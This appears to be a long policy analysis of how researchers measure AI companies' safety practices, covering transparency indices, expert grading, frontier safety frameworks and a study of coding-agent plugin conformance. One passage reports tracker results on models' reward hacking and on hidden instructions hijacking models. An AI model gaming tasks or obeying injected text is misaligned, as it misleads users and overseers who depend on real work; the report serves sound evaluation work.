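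The commitments have since lost much of their importance, though nobody has formally withdrawn them. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so a company could now argue that some have lapsed. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All but xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83*, the Accord calls for internal controls on models, a team to oversee them, outside assessments, and a board committee that receives the reports. Researchers could easily turn these into indicators. Outsiders can often find out whether a board has such a committee, but if the reports stay with the board, most of the other scores would again depend on what companies choose to disclose.

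### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids part of this difficulty because it measures disclosure itself. A company that has published nothing about its training data is not transparent about it, whatever the company does in private. A score of zero can still be wrong if the researchers overlook a document, but it doesn't depend on conduct they cannot see.

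Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each has 100 indicators covering how a company built its flagship model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Some concern safety, such as whether outsiders tested the model for risks before release. Others concern energy use or the instructions given to the people who produce training data. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the earlier progress has reversed.

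The public did learn more as the score rose from 37 to 58, but partly because the researchers asked companies for information. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as six months before, but it covered fourteen developers instead of ten and gathered evidence differently. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves and then let companies contest the scores. In 2024 they required each company to submit a report, which could include facts the company had never published before. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

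The fall to 41 is harder to interpret. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), made several of them harder to meet. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were also scored for the first time, and Midjourney and xAI each received the lowest score, 14. Without those two, the average would have been between 45 and 46, so they account for nearly five points of the seventeen-point fall.

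Following the same companies from one edition to the next removes the second problem but not the first. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. All six faced the same new indicators, so the tougher questions alone can hardly explain why Mistral lost so much more than Amazon. The clearest evidence of a decline is when a company stops publishing facts it once published. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing and energy it had used to train its model. A year later it did not disclose these figures for its new model, even though the company was among the three highest scorers.

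A company's own effort also affects its score. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition and six whose reports the research team wrote. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) wrote their own, while the research team wrote those of the three lowest (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI). Companies that are already open may be more willing to fill in a long form, but a company's staff also know where its documents are and can publish a missing fact to gain a point. Still, Anthropic did not write its own report and scored above OpenAI, which did.

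For the companies that sent no report, the team also used AI agents to look for the evidence. Wan and colleagues found that agents meaningfully improved the search for information about company practices but could not fully replace people. Researchers still reviewed every item that an agent retrieved, and the whole edition took them a year. Newer agents may search better than those used in 2025, but scoring would still require deciding whether a passage meets the criterion. The two people who scored the White House commitments disagreed on that about a quarter of the time.

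### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks experts for an overall judgement instead. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, research papers, news reports, test results and a survey sent to the companies. They arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company a grade from A to F in every domain, with a written justification. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

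Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and Meta (1.32) received a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the domain of existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of extremely capable systems, the highest grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed. This edition was still the latest on the Future of Life Institute's home page at the start of December 2026.

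The letter grades exaggerate some changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, from December, gave OpenAI a C+. OpenAI then slipped to a C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the C+ boundary of 2.3. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to be explained by the grade boundaries. The institute also added two indicators on current harms between the editions.

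Experts can consider things that a fixed list of questions would miss. Meta's written whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which prevents a former employee from criticising the company. The panel also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels, a change that a researcher checking only whether a framework exists would have missed.

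This flexibility makes the grades hard to check. Wang and colleagues published all 480 of their decisions with reasons, so a reader can discover the problem with Adobe's bounty. Nobody outside the institute can calculate how often its seven reviewers agreed. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- in that category and DeepSeek an F. There may be good reasons for the difference, and the institute writes that these companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, but the averages alone do not explain it. The institute also chose the panel, and at least two of its members founded organisations that campaign for stricter control of AI. That does not make them wrong about the companies, but a panel of people who think catastrophe unlikely would probably have given different grades for existential safety.

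Mistral's view of existential risk can explain its failing grade in that domain, but not all of its low scores. The institute faults Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of the most advanced models and for not presenting any strategy to control them. A company that rejects the domain's premise is unlikely to do well in it. But Mistral also failed in risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance, and its best grade was a D- for information sharing. It also had one of the three lowest scores on the Transparency Index, which did not score companies on their views about catastrophic risk.

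### Why the rankings differ

Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI appear in all three projects. The table gives each company's group in the Transparency Index and its change since 2024. All four fall in the middle group of seven companies, which averaged 36.

| Company | White House indicators passed (evidence to December 2024) | Transparency Index (December 2025) | Panel's grade and score (evidence to June 2026) |
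|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Middle group, down 5 points | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Middle group, down 14 points | C (2.28) |
| Google | 76.7% | Middle group, down 6 points | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7% | Middle group, down 29 points | D+ (1.32) |

Meta comes last of the four in every column. The rankings differ mainly on OpenAI, which leads only on the White House commitments and is third in the Transparency Index. It beat Anthropic on the commitments by 25 passes to 24. OpenAI gained points for a partnership on cancer care and for training courses for teachers, because the companies had promised to help address society's greatest challenges. Anthropic scored zero on that commitment. The two projects rank the companies in nearly the same order where their indicators are similar. On public reporting, the part of the White House study closest to the Transparency Index, Anthropic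 passed all seven indicators, Google six, and OpenAI and Meta five each.

The White House study and the Transparency Index are not independent, however. Klyman and Bommasani worked on both, and the White House study took its method from the Index. The evidence also spans about a year and a half. The White House study scored OpenAI on its o1 model and the Transparency Index scored it on o3, and both models were out of date by the time of the panel's review.

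The differences are larger among companies that appear in only two of the projects. A company can be open about how it built a model without having a plan for what to do if the model turns out to be dangerous. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index, the highest score in the Index's history, but passed only 53 per cent of the White House indicators. It publishes a great deal about its data and models, but Wang and colleagues found nothing that met their criteria on testing by people who try to make a model misbehave, the security of weights or bug bounties. DeepSeek is in the middle group for transparency, but the panel gave it a failing grade.

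These projects measure different things. The Transparency Index records what a company has told the public. Wang and colleagues check whether public documents show that a company did what it promised in 2023, including promises that have little to do with safety. The panel's seven experts judge whether the company's practices are good enough. Averaging the three results into one safety ranking would hide these differences.

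### Do companies earn points for paperwork?

Critics can object that a company with a large communications department will score well on any of these measures, however it behaves. The published scores partly support this objection. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises in which staff attacked its own systems, but received no point because it had not described which risks the exercises covered. All sixteen companies received a point for joining a consortium run by an American government institute. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations. Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child abuse, but they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

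The Future of Life Institute lists ways companies can raise their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Two of its three recommendations for DeepSeek are largely about documents. One is to publish a safety framework and its governance structure, and the other is to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. DeepSeek could write these documents in a month without changing how it trains or tests a model.

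Wang and colleagues reply that companies which make public promises should account for them publicly, especially if they claim to favour transparency. They concede that full openness about security could weaken it. But at least one company had published enough to pass each of the three indicators on weights, so they think others could disclose more without harming themselves. This is a fair argument for asking companies to publish, but it does not show that a company publishing nothing has broken its promise. Their main recommendation, that future commitments should specify what would count as proof and require companies to report on it, fits the evidence better.

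The objection has less force against the Transparency Index, which sets out to measure disclosure. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the effort companies put in considerably affects their scores. They regard the reports as useful in themselves, because customers, journalists and legislators can use the facts in them. The 2024 reports support this view, since they contained information that nobody outside the companies had seen. But the score does not measure safety, so IBM's 95 is no evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

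The institute wants its grades to put pressure on companies by making their practices visible, and its panel can give less weight to a company's documents when its conduct contradicts them. xAI has published a safety framework but still received a failing overall grade. The panel also needs companies to supply information, however. In the institute's own announcement of the December edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) reported that five companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time. This kind of pressure seems able to get companies to disclose information, but it is much harder to establish from public evidence whether it changes how they test and release their models.

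Measurements of the models themselves offer a partial check on the panel's ranking. The AI safety company Gray Swan has launched a tracker that compares models' behaviour as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results on reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, with rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent for two Claude models. xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9 per cent. These results match the panel's order, but Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8 per cent, although the panel ranks Google DeepMind third and xAI seventh. Two other Google models did best on a different test, which measures whether hidden instructions in a text can hijack a model. A single grade for a company cannot capture the differences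 between its models, which can be larger than the differences between developers.

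## Frameworks that developers write for themselves

The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised four companies for weakening earlier pledges. The companies could do so because a developer writes its own frontier safety framework and may change it whenever it likes. Outsiders measure the company against this framework, so its compliance can rise either because it behaves better or because it has made the framework easier to satisfy.

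A small calculation separates these two causes. Let *C*(*a*, *t*) be the score that conduct *a* earns under text *t*, and suppose a company moves from conduct *a*₀ under text *t*₀ to conduct *a*₁ under text *t*₁. The change in its score is

*C*(*a*₁, *t*₁) − *C*(*a*₀, *t*₀) = [*C*(*a*₁, *t*₀) − *C*(*a*₀, *t*₀)] + [*C*(*a*₁, *t*₁) − *C*(*a*₁, *t*₀)]

The first bracket compares the old and new conduct using the old text, and the second compares the old and new texts using the new conduct.

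Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is an example. The first version required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and the new version extended the interval to six. In its log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) admits that the last round before the change finished three days late. If a punctual round scores 1 and a late one 0, a company that keeps testing every three months and three days goes from 0 to 1 under the new version, and the whole rise comes from the second bracket. Anthropic said it made the change because the shorter interval led to rushed tests of lower quality. If so, the easier text may have improved safety. Anthropic reported four lapses at the time and changed or clarified its policy in response to three of them. The remaining lapse was that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out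 a model's full ability, and Anthropic began to track those gaps.

A score for compliance with such a framework means little unless readers also know how strict the framework is. Researchers must therefore separately measure whether a framework exists, how strict it is, and whether the company follows it.

### Twelve of twenty signatories

The latest full count of frameworks seems to be METR's, from December 2025. By then, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments, and twelve of them (60 per cent) had published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a conference in June 2026, uses the same figures and concludes that eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, have failed to honour their promise.

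METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies, rather than eight, as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It leaves IBM and Samsung off that list, and notes that IBM has summarised its existing AI governance. Counting both companies as publishers would raise the rate to 70 per cent, but a summary of existing governance should count only if it contains the risk thresholds that the Seoul text calls for.

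The number may have changed since, though Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026. The count has also become less informative for the largest developers, because a new framework may show only that a company obeys California's law.

### How much the texts demand

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what the twelve frameworks contain. It scores each one on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, who had adapted practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Campos also co-wrote the 2025 study, so the team applied a standard that one of its members had helped write.

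The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the company has defined the maximum risk it will accept, which it might express as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A company receives one of seven marks, between 0 and 100 per cent, on each criterion. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). One researcher gave the initial marks for three of the groups and another for the fourth, and two colleagues then reviewed them all. The team published its reasons for all 780 marks.

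Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 and G42, of the United Arab Emirates, at 24. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues warn against reading these scores as exam marks. They call their criteria an aspirational benchmark and write that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the industries they borrowed from have had decades of practice.

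To find a more attainable standard, they took the highest mark any company had earned on each criterion and averaged these marks with the usual weights. This "peer ceiling" is 54 per cent, three times the median. A company could reach it just by copying what its competitors have already written. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because the best of twelve marks will often be one where the scorers were generous. Stelling and colleagues also caution that on 16 of the 65 criteria the best mark went to a company outside the five leading developers, and that such companies may promise more because they face less pressure to follow through.

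The weights affect the order. G42 owes its third place to its 38 per cent for governance. If one averages only the other three groups, it falls to just under 20 per cent, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23, and OpenAI overtakes Anthropic by 33 to 29. (SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses.)

A high score also doesn't mean that a framework is strict, because the study measures how much a company has specified. A company earns credit for defining a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. xAI's limit on dishonesty, for example, is precise but would allow a model that lies on 49 per cent of the questions.

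Commitments still need to be specific, because a company cannot break one that has no definite content. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify their pause commitments with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining acceptable risk in terms that an outsider could verify. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute similarly wrote that the frameworks "have weak teeth".

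Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and some of the changes made breaches harder to find. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of its framework that it would update a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) through adversarial testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", wording that no conduct could violate. Google DeepMind also removed a numerical example, doubling the pace of 2020–2024, from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. The threshold now refers to "historical rates".

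xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Its final version of August did not. In between, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. The draft covered only models not yet in development, so xAI could have argued that Grok 4 was exempt. But an outsider who applied the draft's numbers to Grok 4 would have found a problem, and one who applied the final text would have had no such numbers to apply.

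A count of broken promises would therefore favour companies that promise little. Critics could easily show that xAI had broken its promise on MASK because the company had named a number. Cohere, at 8 per cent, has made far fewer promises that critics could check.

### Two disputes about kept promises

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that exposed xAI's missed deadline, compares what companies do with what they have promised. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the group's allegations against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. It is the accuser's account, though it includes the companies' answers. The OpenAI and Google cases are hard to settle for different reasons.

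OpenAI's framework requires "robust and effective safeguards" before the release of any model with "High" capability in a tracked area. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classified this way in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argues that the model therefore needed safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI announced that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

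OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone on long tasks. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear and did not support this reading. OpenAI broke its promise if they are right. If OpenAI is right, the duty depends on an ability that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to evaluate, so a breach would probably be hard to establish. OpenAI could rewrite the sentence to remove the ambiguity, but that would not show what it required when GPT-5.3-Codex came out.

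The dispute with Google is mainly about facts. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The update scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which made Gallagher suspect that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

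The jump on ARC-AGI-2 looks like a material increase in performance, whatever the underlying model was. Gallagher asked about publication, but the promise she quotes was to evaluate, so Google may well have kept it if it ran the additional tests before 12 February. Only Google's records could show whether it ran them. No independent body was responsible for checking those records before the release, or for deciding what OpenAI's sentence meant.

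### Anthropic changes its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, the most debated revision of any framework so far. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would have matching safeguards ready or stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, likewise describe the old safeguards as requirements for keeping risk at an acceptable level, backed by a commitment to pause.

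The new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", meaning the recommendations. It still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both of which concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

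- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

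Neither promise applies if a competitor has a similar model and weak safeguards. Anthropic considers this likely enough to prepare for. If it then goes ahead partly because competitors would do so anyway, it must publish its reasoning. When that argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must both approve the report. A clarification in April added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

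The table shows how the same conduct would score before and after two of Anthropic's revisions. ASL-3 is the set of stricter safeguards that Anthropic first activated in May 2025.

| Conduct | Older text | Newer text |
|---|---|---|
| Security under ASL-3 could not stop a sophisticated insider who works for no government | Falls short (version 2.1) | No failure on this point (version 2.2) |
| Anthropic trains a highly capable model without adequate safeguards while a competitor does the same | Breach, unless Anthropic has first lowered its required safeguards (version 2.2) | No breach of the promise to delay (version 3.0) |
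| Anthropic publishes no general report on the risks of its models for seven months | No breach (version 2.2) | Breach, since a report is due every three to six months (version 3.0) |

The first change took effect in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic's security would have failed the older test, though it looks convenient. The older text in the second row was also less absolute than its reputation. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The third row shows that a revision can be stricter in one place and looser in another.

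Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials don't finish before stronger models are available. Governments had acted slowly, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. A report by the research institute RAND describes the security needed against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Its central argument is that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

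Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that the old text created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if a company must stop when its own tests detect danger, it has a motive to design tests that miss it, so a looser rule may lead companies to measure more honestly.

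Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as replacing hard commitments with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. METR's policy director, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, fears a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and never crosses a line that forces a decision. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence by someone at Anthropic, replies that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones. This fairly answers the charge of bad faith, but it also means that anyone who took the old text as a firm guarantee overrated it.

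The change affects Anthropic's obligations as well as the wording of its policy. In the situation with the careless competitor, Anthropic previously had to stop or lower its required safeguards, and now it has to explain why it is continuing. Anthropic also cannot rewrite the Seoul commitments, which rule out both developing and deploying a model if the risks stay above the company's thresholds. A researcher could score Anthropic's conduct against those commitments whatever the current policy contains, although Anthropic chooses the thresholds.

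Anyone who measures compliance with the policy now has to specify which version they are measuring against. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, the fifth version in less than five months. SaferAI's figure of 34 per cent is for version 2.2.

### Legal force and procedural audits

SB 53 already makes a large developer's published framework binding in California, and laws in New York and Illinois will do the same in those states. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to describe their testing for dangerous capabilities "in detail", which should leave less room for vagueness. Zhang and colleagues report that repeated violations can cost up to $3 million.

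These laws bind a company to the document it publishes to comply with them, which may not be its best-known one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards for each. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures and meet legal requirements in other documents. If Gallagher is right, Anthropic could break a detailed promise in the policy without violating the framework that California enforces.

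No developer has yet had to undergo the yearly procedural audit that Illinois' SB 315 will require from 2028. According to METR's account of the law, last updated on 28 July 2026, the auditor must understand the safety of frontier models and have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but may require the auditor to read it on the premises and make no copies.

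The auditor will check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, and whether it published the required reports on its models. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

An audit like this would probably have settled the dispute about Deep Think, because the auditor could have looked up which tests Google ran and when. It would have helped less with GPT-5.3-Codex. Internal records would show which safeguards were active, but the auditor would still have to decide what OpenAI's framework required, and the word "substantially" leaves room for a lenient answer. The audit would not assess whether 50 per cent is a sensible limit on dishonesty. Gallagher thinks an auditor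 would probably find that Anthropic complies with its legal framework, because the company designed the framework to be easy to meet.

Anthropic's voluntary policy provides for a yearly outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", much like the audit in Illinois. It goes further than the Illinois law by also providing for outside experts to judge the reasoning in Anthropic's risk reports and the level of risk, and to publish their disagreements. This second review is compulsory only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. When Anthropic introduced the rule, it wrote that its models at the time did not yet require such a review. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request one in other cases.

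### Should developers write their own standards?

Developers know their systems better than legislators do, and the technology changes faster than the law. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers it a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe what frameworks must contain. Conditional promises let companies prepare for dangers without first agreeing on whether those dangers are close. A company can also fix a bad rule quickly, as Anthropic may have done with its three-month interval.

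Some evidence suggests that these frameworks have changed what developers do. By its own account, Anthropic developed better filters for blocking dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons in order to meet its ASL-3 standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and California, New York and the EU later wrote the idea into law or official guidance. The other companies might have acted without Anthropic's example, but the sequence fits the claim that a voluntary standard can spread.

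The main argument against these frameworks concerns companies' incentives. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Version 3.0 partly supports their prediction, since Anthropic itself cites competition. Some frameworks also tie a company's duties to what its competitors do. Meta's most serious threshold, for example, applies only if its model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. The Frontier Model Forum answers that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors take fewer precautions.

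Gallagher's preferred model is financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. The board would need to know enough about frontier models to write good rules, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies. A smaller step that would help with measurement is for companies to publish every old version of a framework, mark the changes and give reasons for them. Anthropic does most of this. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes that weakened xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. Researchers can use old versions to score a company's conduct against its earlier commitments, though only where the company has disclosed that conduct.

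## Machine tests of files and generated content

The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think were hard to settle because one depended on an ambiguous sentence and the other on records inside Google. When a requirement is unambiguous and concerns a public file, a program can check it across tens of thousands of cases. A large recent study did this with plugins for coding agents. It covers a packaging standard rather than a safety standard, but it is a good test of how far automation can go when the check itself is nearly perfect.

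### How a schema validator works

Coding agents such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot read and edit software and run commands. Users extend them with plugins, which are folders of instructions, commands and connections to outside tools. Each agent maker used to have its own rules for arranging these folders. On 24 July 2026 a working group published version 1.0.0 of the Agent Plugins specification, so that one plugin could run on any agent. The specification requires a manifest, a file at the top of the folder that gives details such as the plugin's name, version and author. The agent finds the plugin's parts by looking in fixed places, such as a subfolder called "skills", so the manifest does not list them.

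The working group also published a schema, a file that sets out the rules for the manifest in a form that software can read. A validator goes through these rules one by one and lists every violation it finds. A manifest with no violations passes. This one fails:

```json
{
  "name": "review-helper",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "description": "Reviews code before a merge"
}
```

The schema requires two fields, "name" and "$schema", and the second is missing. It identifies the version of the rules that the manifest follows. Adding one line after the opening bracket makes the manifest pass:

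```json
  "$schema": "<address of the version 1.0.0 schema>",
```

The schema is also closed, so any field it doesn't name is a violation. But the specification treats some violations differently from others, as a few changes to the example show.

| Manifest | Passes the schema? | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| As first printed | No | Reject the whole plugin |
| With the "$schema" line | Yes | Load it |
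| With that line and an extra field called "skills" | No | Load it, but report and ignore the extra field |
| With that line and the name "Review Helper" | No, because names must be in lower case | Reject the whole plugin |

Anyone who runs the validator on the same file gets the same result. The validator can still wrongly fail a file if the schema does not match the written standard. The specification's contributors have noted two cases where the schema is stricter than the text.

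### A count of 68,072 plugins

Sahu (2026), in *Packaged, But Not Portable*, tested 68,072 plugins from 30,655 public GitHub repositories about two months after the standard came out. Finding the plugins was harder than checking them, because GitHub's code search returns only files that match the query, and at most 1,000 of them. In an early pass, Sahu searched for manifests in the folder that one company's agent uses, and 89 per cent of the plugins found had that company's folder. That figure reflected the query, and a different query would have made a different company look dominant.

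To reduce this problem, Sahu used searches only to choose which repositories to examine. The queries covered particular companies' folders, marketplace lists, and manifests that declare the new schema. A program then listed every file in each chosen repository and identified everything arranged like a plugin, whether or not it matched a query. Sahu also recorded which queries had led to each plugin, so that others could leave out particular queries and recalculate a result.

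Only 13,417 plugins (19.7 per cent) had a manifest at the top of the folder, where the standard requires it. The others kept theirs in a folder meant for one company's agent. Only 4,237 plugins (6.2 per cent) conformed to the standard.

Most of the failures behind that figure were trivial, although it suggests that almost no one had adopted the standard. Sahu rescored the manifests, counting only violations that would make an agent reject the plugin. As written, 6.4 per cent would load, but adding a correct "$schema" line to every manifest would alone raise that to 96.6 per cent. Most of the remaining 3.4 per cent had invalid names. Sahu seems not to have considered where the manifest is, however. An agent that looks only at the top of the folder would find no manifest in four-fifths of the plugins, so most authors would also have to move or copy the file, though both changes together would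 still take only a few minutes.

With the line added, 27,291 plugins (40.2 per cent) would load only with some fields discarded. Subtracting these from the 96.6 per cent that would load leaves about 56 per cent that would pass the schema in full. The rate is therefore 6 per cent counting manifests that pass now, 56 per cent counting those that would pass with the added line, and 97 per cent counting those that an agent would then load.

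Sahu considers a discarded field worse than a rejection because nothing reports it. But the specification requires agents to report each field they ignore, so this is a problem only with agents that break that rule. The harm also depends on the field. In 32 per cent of plugins, the manifest lists skills or tool connections. An agent can usually find these in the folder anyway, so discarding the list does little damage. Some manifests declare that the plugin needs another plugin to work. Version 1.0.0 has no place for this information, and if an agent ignores it, the plugin may load and then fail.

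The missing line may also indicate that an author had not read the standard. Among the manifests that would load unchanged, at most about 4 per cent had a field that the agent must discard, compared with 40 per cent of the whole collection. Authors who included the line had probably read the standard and followed the rest of it. If GitHub added the line to every manifest, the loading rate would jump, but the other authors would know no more about the standard.

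A validator can also check the wrong copy of a manifest. Of the plugins in the study, 9,857 had two or more manifests, usually because the author wanted to support several agents. Sahu compared the copies in a random sample of 3,998 of these plugins and found differences in 95.6 per cent. In 7.3 per cent, even the plugin's name differed.

### Did the search favour conforming plugins?

One group of queries searched for manifests that declare the version 1.0.0 schema and found 1,703 repositories. Since a missing declaration is the main reason plugins fail, these queries selected plugins that were likely to pass. Sahu repeated the analysis of where authors put their manifests using only the 36,157 plugins found without searching for company folders, and found the same pattern. But the paper doesn't give a conformance rate that excludes the results of the schema queries.

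If no other query would have found those 1,703 repositories and each supplied one conforming plugin, removing them would leave 2,534 of 66,369 plugins conforming, or 3.8 per cent instead of 6.2. The true effect could be smaller, because other queries probably found many of the same repositories, or larger, because some repositories contain several plugins.

The searches for company folders bias the rate in the opposite direction, downward. They found most of the repositories, and only 2.0 per cent of plugins tied to a single company's folder conformed. The rate was 23.2 per cent for plugins with no such folder, many of which the searches may have missed. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so 6.2 per cent is the rate for this collection but only a guess at the rate for all plugins.

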